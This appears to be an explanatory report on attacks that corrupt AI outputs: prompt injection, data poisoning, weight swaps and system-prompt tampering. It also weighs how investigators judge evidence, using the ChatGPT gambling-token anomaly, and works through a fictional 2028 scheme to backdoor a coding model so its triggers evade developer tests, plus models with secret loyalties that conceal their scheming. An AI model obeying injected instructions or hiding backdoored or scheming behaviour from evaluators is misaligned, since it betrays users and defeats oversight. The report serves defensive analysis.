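# AI-enabled cyber warfare and the evidence that attacks on model outputs have begun

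## What it means to attack a model's outputs

An attack on model outputs is an attempt to make someone else's AI system say or do what the attacker wants. Such a system is usually built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which token, or small piece of text, is likely to come next. When an attack succeeds, users who ask ordinary questions get answers that serve the attacker, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Researchers call the wider field adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a common vocabulary for it.

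In a fictional case, a haulage company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a large developer's model. A clerk in accounts finds a payment blocked and asks the assistant for the bank's support number. The bank publishes its number on its website, but a fraudster wants the assistant to give the fraudster's number instead, so that he can pose as bank support and ask the clerk for the company's login codes. Real criminals do plant false contact details for chatbots to repeat. How the fraudster could get the assistant to give the false number depends on how the assistant arrives at its answer.

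### Where an answer comes from

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. Developers gather and filter a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, then run a training process that adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, along with feedback on good and bad answers, to train the model to answer questions usefully. The weights then stay fixed until the developer updates them. If the bank's number appeared often enough in the training text, the model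 may be able to reproduce it from the weights alone.

The model receives the clerk's question along with other text. The operator, here the haulage company, has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describe what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The software puts these instructions before whatever the clerk types. Many systems also use retrieval, in which the software searches the company's files or the web for relevant passages and pastes them into the same text. The model then generates its answer as a continuation of all this text.

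Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Older software can keep the two apart. A well-built database receives its commands separately from data such as a customer's name, so it doesn't run a name that looks like a command. A language model doesn't guarantee this separation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

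Developers try to train models to make the distinction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority so that a model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. This probably helps, but the resulting behavior is still a learned tendency. David C counts such training among the attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

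An attack on a model's outputs can do more harm when the model is part of an agent. In an agent, software calls the model repeatedly, turns some of its output into actions such as opening a web page, running a command or sending a message, and feeds the results back in as text. Whatever the agent finds on a page can therefore influence what it does next. If the clerk asks an agent to get the payment unblocked, the false contact page that would have produced a wrong number might instead lead the agent to send the company's account details to the fraudster, without anyone making a call. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that once an attacker can hijack an agent's tools, the consequences extend beyond text to running code, altering files and making network requests.

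### AI as a tool, AI as a target

In an attack on a model's outputs, AI is the target, and the attacker manipulates the AI that the victim uses. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, which takes no hacking skill. Warnings about AI and hacking often concern AI as a tool instead, where the attacker uses a model to carry out an operation and the victim may not own any AI. For example, the EU's cybersecurity agency said in November 2026 that AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation, as Euronews reported in *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

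AI can be both a tool and a target in the same operation. In March 2026 the security firm CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which describes how it pointed its own AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. The agent was a tool, and Lilli would have become a target in the sense used here if CodeWall had changed how it answered, which the firm says it could have done. The subject here is AI as a target, and AI as a tool matters only where someone uses it to attack one.

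### Integrity

Security specialists aim to protect three properties, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (systems work when people need them). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each kind of breach. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, knocking out a data centre breaches availability, and planting a backdoor breaches integrity. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The clerk's wrong number is also an integrity breach, since the assistant is running and has leaked nothing when it answers.

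Definitions of integrity vary in breadth, and this report needs a broad one. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and have in mind changes to the weights, the training data and the infrastructure. A fraudster who only puts up a web page modifies none of these. Vassilev and colleagues say an integrity violation forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce output that suits the attacker. This broader definition covers the web page.

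This definition includes some attacks whose results belong to another category. For example, an email with hidden instructions can make an assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The result is a loss of confidentiality, but it happens because the assistant did what the attacker wanted. The definition excludes jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, because the user is the attacker and no one else is relying on the answer.

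### Training data

The fraudster's slowest option is to publish web pages that pair the bank's name with the false number. Developers collect training text from all over the internet, so these pages have a chance of ending up in a future model's training data. This is called training-data poisoning, and for pre-training it requires no access to the developer. Vassilev and colleagues note that some published datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address on the list and change the content it serves.

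Planting text in training data gives an attacker little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne call it a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering or influence the model as intended. The attacker may not need much text, since laboratory work suggests that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. However, changing the phone number a model gives for a bank looks harder than making it respond to a nonsense trigger phrase, because the bank's genuine number is presumably all over the same training text. Tampering with post-training data is more likely to work, but most of that data is private, and reaching it generally takes an insider. Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers are a partial exception, because developers may train on those too.

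*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies data poisoning as persistent and prompt injection as transient. If poisoning succeeds, the false association stays in the model's weights until the developer retrains or replaces the model. It also reaches all of the model's thousands of customers, not just the haulage company.

The clerk has little chance of noticing the wrong number, because the model states it confidently and gives no source. The Israeli research institute INSS stresses that victims of poisoning may never see the original manipulation, only its effects, and that it can stay inactive until a particular context triggers it. The developer might catch the pages while filtering the training data, but poisoning is much harder to deal with after training. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) finds that poisoned weights are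 more diffuse than malicious code stored on a website, and harder to detect and remove. If the model gave everybody the wrong number, the bank would at least get complaints, but it might not if a backdoor made the model give that number only when the question mentioned the haulage company.

### Stored weights

A finished model is a set of files, and someone with access to them, such as an insider or an intruder in the developer's or operator's storage, can change or replace them. The fraudster could also avoid breaking in, because companies commonly build on models that others have made available. He or she could take a freely downloadable model, train it to give the false number, and upload the result under a plausible name. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in such models survived further training by the people who downloaded them.

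Altering a model's file gives an attacker much more precision than poisoning the web, because the attacker can test the altered model before anyone else uses it. The effect lasts as long as the file is in use.

Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, because it makes a model's performance drop sharply compared with the records developers keep during training. They worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They propose using a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which will almost certainly change if the file does. An engineer who compares fingerprints would notice the swap at once, though the clerk probably never would. But a checksum shows only that a file is the same as before, so if the haulage company downloaded a doctored model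 on day one, every later check will pass.

### The operator's standing instructions

A fraudster would need to add only one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to give a particular number when staff ask about this bank. This requires permission to edit the prompt, or a way into wherever the company stores it, but no knowledge of machine learning. The change takes effect with the next question and lasts until somebody restores the old text.

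In May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning, according to the company. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and video games. Users noticed the same day, and the posts appeared to have stopped by Thursday, Newsday (2025) reported. The change was easy to notice because it appeared in answers to unrelated questions. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck asked about a dog-show photograph, got the same talking points as everyone else, and concluded that somebody had hard-coded the reply and made it appear too often. An instruction that affected only questions about one bank would have been much harder to notice.

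Lilli shows how exposed these instructions can be. CodeWall found them in a database that its agent could write to, and says an attacker could have rewritten them without leaving a trace in any log. Whether a change leaves a trace surely depends on what a company chooses to log, and CodeWall sells security testing, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo) reports McKinsey's reply that it had fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. That reply addresses the confidentiality of client data, but not the integrity of the instructions. To establish whether anyone had changed them, an operator would need a protected copy to compare with the instructions in use.

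### Retrieved content

If the assistant searches the web, the fraudster can bypass the company and the developer by writing something for the search to find. Vassilev and colleagues call this resource control, which is the power to change a page, document or email that the system will later take in.

The fraudster can use it in two ways. The first is to publish a page that looks like the bank's help centre and carries the false number. The assistant then works as designed and repeats that number. The second is to hide an instruction in a page about something else, such as freight tariffs, telling any model that processes the page to give the false number for the bank. This is indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model receives instructions and documents in a single stream of text. Attackers can use documents inside a company as well as pages on the open web. *Shifting from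 Injection to Interaction* describes a support portal much like the haulage company's, in which an employee asks a question and the software fetches a poisoned internal document, then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Text that gives instructions to the AI agents that read it can come from companies as well as criminals. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, as an anti-abuse measure, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said in December 2026 that it would stop. Defenders have not solved the problem. Four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, attributes all four to the same flaw.

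Banerjee and Aarne do not expect criminals to be leading attackers of frontier models, because such attacks take a lot of effort and ordinary theft or ransomware pays better. Their reasoning seems right for poisoned weights but wrong for a fake help page, which costs almost nothing to make.

The effect is called "transient" because it normally ends when the page disappears or the search stops returning it. But an agent with a memory can save the false number in its notes and recall it in later, benign tasks, even after the attacker has stopped doing anything. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) treats this danger as the defining property of memory poisoning.

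The clerk is also most likely to notice an attack at retrieval, provided that the assistant shows its sources and the clerk looks at them. The operator can review any records that exist. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. The developer could examine the model's weights and find nothing wrong.

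### The software and tools around the model

Even in ChatGPT or Claude, the model is part of a larger system that includes a web interface, input checks and output processing (*FALC*, 2026). Agents add connections to calendars, databases and payment systems. Much of the code in these systems comes from outside suppliers, which makes supply-chain attacks possible. For example, a fraudster could compromise a component that a haulage company installs and trusts, and reach the company's AI assistant through it.

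The component might be a directory tool that gives the assistant a false phone number, or display code that replaces the model's correct number on the clerk's screen. Either change can last until an update or a clean reinstallation removes it. The company's ordinary security staff are best placed to find it, because they can compare the installed software with the supplier's original. With the display code, they would also find that the model's logged answer differs from what the clerk saw, whereas someone who tested only the model would get the right number every time.

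## What would count as evidence of an attack

When the assistant gives the clerk a wrong number, the answer looks the same whether a fraudster planted the number or the model made it up. Investigators have to work backwards from the answer, and five questions divide up the work:

1. Did someone plant or change something?
2. Did a deployed model take it in?
3. Did the model's outputs change as a result?
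4. Did that serve an attack?
5. Who did it?

A confident yes to any of the first four leaves the next one open, and each needs its own kind of record.

Suppose investigators find a web page that pairs the bank's name with the false number. To settle the first question, they need a copy of the page and a date for it, perhaps from a web archive or the company that hosts it. For a system prompt they would want an edit history, and for a model's weights, a checksum from before the suspected change. The page's date matters because a page that went up in June can't have influenced weights that the developer fixed in March. Even with a date, the page shows only that somebody put the number there, and perhaps no model ever read it.

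The second question is best answered from logs. A web server records which crawlers fetched a page, an operator may log the passages its assistant retrieved, and a developer knows, at least in principle, which documents went into training. Outsiders rarely see these records, so they tend to infer uptake from the model's output. That is risky because a model can reproduce a passage that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) demonstrates this, in one experiment by training on copies of a passage in which random tokens had replaced some of the original ones. A model is very unlikely to produce a fraudster's ten-digit phone number by chance, but it might have learned the number from a forum where victims were warning each other about it.

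To answer the third question, investigators need to compare the assistant's answers with and without the page. If the operator's log shows that the assistant retrieved the page, they can remove it from the search index and repeat the original question many times, because a model's answers vary. The comparison is much harder when the suspected cause lies in training, because the developer would have to retrain the model without the page or use an earlier version that differs in many other ways.

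The fourth question is about purpose. Calls to the false number, stolen login codes and missing money would all be evidence of it. A failed attempt is still an attack, but the evidence of purpose then has to come from the planted text. A hidden instruction to send passwords to a stranger leaves little doubt about purpose, even if no model followed it. Losses alone don't establish an attack, since a company can also lose money when its assistant makes an ordinary mistake.

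Answering the fifth question requires evidence that connects the act to a person or organisation, such as payments for the web hosting, servers the same group has used before, or an informant. Investigators can answer the first four questions and still have no suspect.

### Innocent explanations

A strange answer usually has an ordinary cause, such as model error or a developer's decision. Errors can look deliberate. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that describes an icon library when the user writes "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when the user leaves out the space. Someone who saw only the second answer might suspect tampering. Similarly, a chatbot that won't discuss a politician, or always describes a dispute in one side's terms, may be following a company rule or reflecting a bias in how the company trained it.

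Other explanations involve text that someone wrote without meaning to influence an AI system. Spammers repeat phrases on web pages to attract people and search engines, and AI developers' crawlers collect those pages along with others. Some subjects are also data voids, where so little reliable material exists that unreliable sources fill the search results. If only one web page discusses a small freight insurer, an assistant will probably repeat what that page says, even if it is wrong.

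Pranks and research are easier to mistake for attacks, because whoever writes them wants a model to react. If a security researcher hides a harmless instruction on a page to see which assistants obey it, the answer to each of the first three questions could be yes. Marketing is harder to classify. A firm that fills its own site with praise for its products, hoping chatbots will repeat it, is advertising. If the firm hides an instruction telling assistants to recommend its products, it is deliberately making other people's systems say what it wants. That meets the definition of an attack, though a much less serious one than stealing login codes.

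### The gambling phrases in ChatGPT

In January 2026 a developer posting as Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had started to put Chinese gambling phrases into its messages and code. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which Codex set out a test plan in Japanese, asked whether it was acceptable, and then added a garbled tool command with a lottery phrase in the middle. The same month, a developer described in the thread *Is ChatGPT hacked?* a model that produced a stream of gambling names in Chinese, with some Thai, instead of calling a tool.

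爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep stuffing porn and gambling ads into titles?", 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that the phrases reached ordinary users in mid-August, when they began to appear at the end of ChatGPT's conversation titles. On 16 October the physicist Pinheiro noticed three characters resembling the name of an online lottery in a notification about a conversation that had been entirely in Portuguese (*Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, 2026). A thread about a gambling string in a chat title was still active on the OpenAI Developer Community forum on 27 November.

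Users suspected a security breach, covert advertising or polluted training data. The developer who asked whether ChatGPT had been hacked found that the system prompt was clean, the model had not searched the web, and the company's OpenAI account showed no sign of unauthorised access. The developer also couldn't reproduce the problem after removing two technical settings, one of which limited tool calls. This evidence makes prompt injection unlikely, but it can't rule out a change made inside OpenAI.

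The best evidence for an innocent explanation comes from research on model vocabularies. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list with a program that starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list is full. A phrase that thousands of spam pages repeat word for word can therefore end up as a single token, unlike a phrase that people use in many variations.

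This happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Within weeks, *Problematic Tokens* (2024) reported gambling and adult terms in its vocabulary. In the main study, *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a panel of six experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. In the August 2025 version, the panel classed 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about adult content. Its definition was broad and included phrases as mild as "watch online". Pinheiro cites the version presented at a conference that November, which puts pornography and gambling together at more than 23% of the long Chinese tokens, against more than 40% in August. By the August count, the total polluted share was 1% in Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17% in DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's earlier vocabulary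 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained no polluted tokens.

OpenAI kept the new vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5, and the models handle the polluted tokens badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat tokens, it repeated 96% of the normal ones but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated them all. The researchers think the model links the phrases because they occur side by side in the first stage of training, but never learns to use them properly because they hardly occur in later stages. As an example of phrases occurring together, they found a Chinese news site in a public training dataset with normal articles in the middle of the page and spam at the top and bottom, where one lottery phrase appeared 67 times.

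That explains where the phrases come from, but not why a model would produce one when nobody has mentioned gambling. 爱范儿 suggests that the model that writes ChatGPT's titles sometimes fails to stop when the title is finished and continues with odd tokens, many of them spam. The evidence is a handful of botched titles, including one that contained the model's private reasoning about the word limit. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this. But the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar fault in an unrelated model, whose reasoning was sometimes interrupted by short bursts of random tokens. At those points the most likely next token was usually a sensible one, often just "the", and the top three together typically had about 70% of the probability. The rest was spread over many unlikely tokens, and the software occasionally picked one of them. If the model still reached a good answer,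 training rewarded the whole sequence, including the junk, so it could unintentionally strengthen the habit.

Parts of the innocent explanation are still unsettled. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes badly behaved tokens to too little training text, and a different problem, clusters of objectionable words in a Qwen model, to too much. It isn't clear that all of OpenAI's spam tokens had too little. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* found that GPT-5 could roughly explain a token meaning "watch explicit videos for free", so the model must have seen it in training at least once, though that doesn't reveal where the text came from. Sources also disagree about other companies' models. 爱范儿 says that models with clean vocabularies never have this problem, while a reply in the forum thread *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese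 text* says that Gemini and others do. If a model with a clean vocabulary produced the same lottery phrases at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against the vocabulary explanation.

Somebody did plant the phrases on the web, but apparently for human readers and search engines. A Chinese user in the Codex thread explains that online lotteries are illegal in mainland China, so their operators advertise by posting such text all over the internet. The phrases ended up in OpenAI's vocabulary and probably had some part in the strange outputs, although nobody outside the company has run a comparison to prove it. Evidence of an attack is missing on the fourth of the five questions. It is hard to see what a lottery operator gains from a phrase in a Japanese programmer's test plan, and nobody has identified a scheme that the phrases serve. The phrases did cause harm. *5.4 API Chinese Characters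 shown in responses during tool calls* describes failed tool calls in a system already in production, but software faults can cause the same failures. The phrases are an anomaly with a plausible innocent cause, and they don't establish an attack.

OpenAI could settle the matter with its own logs, as it did when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that a personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't, and found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets. It also tracked the habit during training and saw it spread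 from outputs with the Nerdy prompt to outputs without it. Without the company's logs, outsiders could only have noticed that the models mentioned goblins often. On the gambling phrases, OpenAI's support staff said in late July that they knew of the issue and expected future models to fix it. By early October, according to 爱范儿, they had not answered further questions on the forum.

### How far a finding should move an investigator

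Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a million web pages of which 100 contain malicious instructions for AI systems. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- true alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.1% of 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

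The scanner is right about 99.9% of the harmless pages, but eleven out of twelve of its alarms are false. If 10,000 of the million pages were malicious, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. A count of alarms therefore means little until someone has read a sample of the flagged pages. Google had trouble with false alarms when it searched the web for planted instructions.

The same reasoning applies to a single suspicious case. It is easiest to do in odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it isn't. The investigators start with the odds of an attack before they have looked at the evidence. They then multiply by how many times likelier each finding would be if there had been an attack than if there hadn't. In a second invented example, the starting odds are 1 to 99, a 1% chance:

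- first finding, five times likelier under attack: 5 to 99, or about 5%
- second, independent finding, twenty times likelier under attack: 100 to 99, or about 50%

The first finding sounds impressive by itself, but the innocent explanation is still much more likely than an attack. With the second, an attack is about as likely as not, which justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

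The second multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent, meaning that the first didn't already lead investigators to expect the second. Fifty forum posts about lottery phrases in Codex may all describe one fault, so investigators shouldn't count them as fifty findings. They can also easily overrate how much a finding favours an attack. Given a vocabulary full of gambling phrases, such phrases in the output are fairly unsurprising without an attacker, though they look sinister to someone who knows nothing about vocabularies. An attacker who could control ChatGPT's outputs would also surely choose something more useful than the name of a lottery app. The multiplier for that finding is probably close to one and may be below it.

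The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports a search of several large industry surveys that found no figure for how often poisoning happens. The page also describes MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue that grades attack techniques as realized, demonstrated or feasible. A grade of "realized" shows that a technique has been used outside the laboratory, but not how likely it is to explain a particular strange answer. Investigators who start from different odds can reach quite different conclusions from identical evidence, so they should at least state the odds they used.

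### When silence is evidence

Nobody has shown that an attack lies behind the gambling phrases. How much does that count against one? It depends on whether an attack would have been noticed. If investigators think an attack is as likely as not, and their monitoring would catch 90% of such attacks, then finding nothing should bring their estimate down to about 9%. If the monitoring would catch only 10%, finding nothing barely moves it, from 50% to about 47%. (These numbers are invented too, and assume that the monitoring never raises a false alarm.)

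A lack of reports is fairly good evidence against tampering as crude as the change to Grok's instructions, which users noticed the same day, but poor evidence against a backdoor that affects only one company's questions about one bank. Good scores on standard tests don't do much to rule out such a backdoor either. Vectra AI cites a study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced a tiny fraction of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on the usual benchmarks.

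Outsiders can easily notice the gambling phrases but would struggle to detect a cause inside OpenAI. The lack of reported victims is informative, because people who lost money after following a chatbot's advice to a gambling site would have had some reason to complain. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of evidence about OpenAI's training process, since they would be unlikely to see such evidence whether or not there had been an attack.

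### Who did it

An intruder in a company's network can leave traces at each step, such as the address of the server that issued the commands, the malicious code, the stolen account, and the hours when someone was typing. Investigators can compare these traces with earlier break-ins. People who plant text on the open web may never touch the victim's systems. They can publish a page from a rented server months before an AI assistant fetches it. Others may copy the text in the meantime, so the copy an investigator finds may have been posted by someone who didn't know its purpose.

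The wording of a text is poor evidence of who wrote it. Anyone can write in Chinese or repeat a government's slogans, including someone who wants to frame that government. The lottery phrases are in Chinese because the spam was, which isn't evidence that the Chinese state was involved. In OpenAI's example, asking a chatbot to write a tweet supporting a political candidate is fine, but a Russian who posts such a tweet while posing as an American is deceiving people. The two tweets could be identical, so an investigator needs to know who controls the account.

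Attribution is easier when the attacker had to break in to plant the text. According to Vectra AI, tampering with a private dataset or document store usually begins with stolen credentials or an account with too many permissions, and security teams already collect records of those. AI companies also have account records when an attacker uses their models. In one case in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI banned accounts "linked to a China-origin influence operation" after a lead from Meta. OpenAI gave a place of origin but did not name a government. It was more cautious in another case, describing "likely inauthentic" accounts that "appeared to be connected" to a wider network.

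Intelligence agencies have formal rules for this kind of wording. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Analysts may separately state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. High confidence generally requires good information from several sources, and low confidence means that the information is scant, fragmentary or doubtful. An agency can therefore judge something likely but have low confidence in that judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

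British agencies use a similar scale. In February 2018 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world the year before. Investigators of NotPetya could examine its code and a compromised software supplier. An agency that had only a web page and a false phone number could seldom justify more than low confidence in naming anyone.

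## Threat analyses and scenarios of future cyber warfare

The fraudster in the haulage example wants one company's login codes. National security analysts worry more about governments, which might want to corrupt a model that banks, armies and ministries all use. Much of their writing is forecasting, so it can't establish that an attack has happened. Readers can still judge a forecast by whether each step follows from the one before, and whether a government would choose that attack over an easier one.

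### A poisoned coding model in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a fictional attack set in late 2028. By then the best AI coding agents match a skilled software engineer, and AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. The figure is plausible. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025.

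In the story, Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions of dollars finding unknown flaws in software and slipping its own flaws into thousands of separate programs. Each target takes separate work, and defenders keep patching the holes. But if a handful of agents write most American code, the spies can corrupt one model and let it write the flaws for them. They go about it like this:

1. They send tailored phishing messages to staff at a leading AI company, steal the credentials of several engineers who work on pre-training, and gain lasting access to its internal systems.
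2. They study the software that filters the company's training data until they know what it lets through.
3. They flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filter, and the company collects it for the next training run.
4. The finished model writes exploitable bugs, but only when it detects an American setting, for example from the way programmers write comments or from naming styles that only federal contractors use.
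5. The company releases the agent, and within weeks millions of engineers are using it. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code.
6. Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to take administrative control of financial, military and industrial systems.

The bugs are subtle, such as a gap in a login check that opens only in an unusual case, or two operations that cause errors when they happen to run in the wrong order. Programmers make mistakes like these all the time. Researchers at the AI company discover the tampering only after nine months. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of software, and Chinese firms gain market share.

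If a model misbehaves around anything American, the developer's own tests might reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest two ways to avoid this. The spies could use a secret passphrase as the trigger and have their recruits inside Western organisations slip it into particular files. Or they could make the model misbehave only when an American codebase appears together with a second trigger, such as the name of a company that the developer's testers would be unlikely to type.

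### Where the plan could fail

Why would the spies need to break in at all, when anyone can publish code? Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic on filters suggests an answer. They start from the laboratory finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, and apply it to an imagined model that learns from 100 trillion tokens of text. They assume that the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned material:

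- poisoned text that must get through: 250 documents × 1,150 tokens ≈ 287,000 tokens
- poisoned text the attacker must publish: 287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens, or 250,000 documents
- share of all the training text: 287 million / 100 trillion ≈ 0.0003%

The share is tiny, which is their point, but a quarter of a million doctored files is a lot to plant unnoticed. Spies who knew how the filter worked could manage with far fewer. The calculation assumes that the laboratory number holds for a much larger model. It also assumes that a model needs no more examples to learn to write plausible security flaws in the right places than to learn a simple reaction to a trigger phrase, which seems optimistic from the attacker's side.

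Poisoning pre-training data appeals to attackers largely because they can do it from outside the company, so it is unclear why spies who already hold engineers' credentials would choose it. They might be able to copy the weights or tamper with the data directly. Using public repositories makes sense if they fear leaving traces inside the company, since a poisoned public file looks like anyone's bad code. But the break-in makes the plan depend on a phishing campaign, which ordinary security can stop.

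The scenario's stealth is also in some tension with its effect. Banerjee and Aarne keep the rate of flaws within the normal range for AI-written software, yet describe a "surge in vulnerabilities" big enough to open American infrastructure to attack. Perhaps the spies benefit mostly from knowing which kinds of flaw to look for. Even then, they have to find each flaw before the bank's own security staff do, often without being able to read the code, because banks don't publish theirs.

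The damage depends on how many companies share the market. At the start of the scenario, a handful of agents write most American code, but by the end the poisoned agent has written nearly all of it. If five agents had equal shares, a poisoned one would write a fifth of the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that governments buy AI from several developers, so that staff can use one system to check another's work. They don't explain how the company's researchers discover the tampering, the detail that would be most useful to defenders.

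The scenario is still possible, and it is useful because it sets out a coherent path that defenders could block at the phishing email, the filter, the tests before release, or the review of finished code. It is not evidence that anyone is following that path. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because every stage has to work. If, hypothetically, each of the six stages had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would work about 12% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would work about 53% of the time. However, a government can try more than once and could reach the same end by other routes, so the risk of a poisoned coding model is higher than the risk of this particular plot.

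### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

The coding model in the story is dangerous because it keeps working well for its users. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack subversion, which makes a model advance the attacker's interests. They distinguish it from sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run.

Banerjee and Aarne think AI developers would notice sabotage fairly easily, through benchmarks and routine performance monitoring. They concede that governments have had little reason to attempt it, because AI was not yet central to weapons development and, as they saw it, the United States and China were not yet in an urgent race to build human-level AI. States have sabotaged military technology and critical infrastructure before, as when the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a comparable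 target as armies come to depend on it.

They divide subversion into three grades. The mildest is a broad ideological bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party. It could do serious harm if every official used the model, but it shows up in testing as well as in use, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder because developers can't easily trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens, and further training may suppress the obvious cases while leaving subtle ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

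The 2028 coding model has a basic backdoor, which is more serious because it can stay hidden throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne regard backdoors as already feasible and say that attacks on integrity are "already happening in the wild". Their example is a researcher who planted text online to bypass the safety training of a DeepSeek model, which is far less serious than an intelligence service corrupting a nation's software.

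Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-run worry is a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger. It works out for itself how to help the attacker in each new situation, and conceals that it is doing so. The attacker might not have to do anything different to create one, because Banerjee and Aarne think the distinction lies mainly in the model's ability. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might turn a stronger one into a competent schemer. When they wrote, they judged that models lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness this would take, but might acquire them in the near future. They are unsure whether anyone could instil a loyalty through pre-training data, because it may need more precise control than planted web pages allow.

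That doubt shifts suspicion towards people inside the company. Junior engineers handle the data and weights directly. Executives can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive who makes a very capable model loyal to himself, and they cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what concentrated power can do without accountability. Theranos and Enron are loose comparisons, since they were frauds on investors or customers. Volkswagen is a closer one, because its engine software recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, much as a backdoored model would behave well for its evaluators.

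### Data poisoning as statecraft

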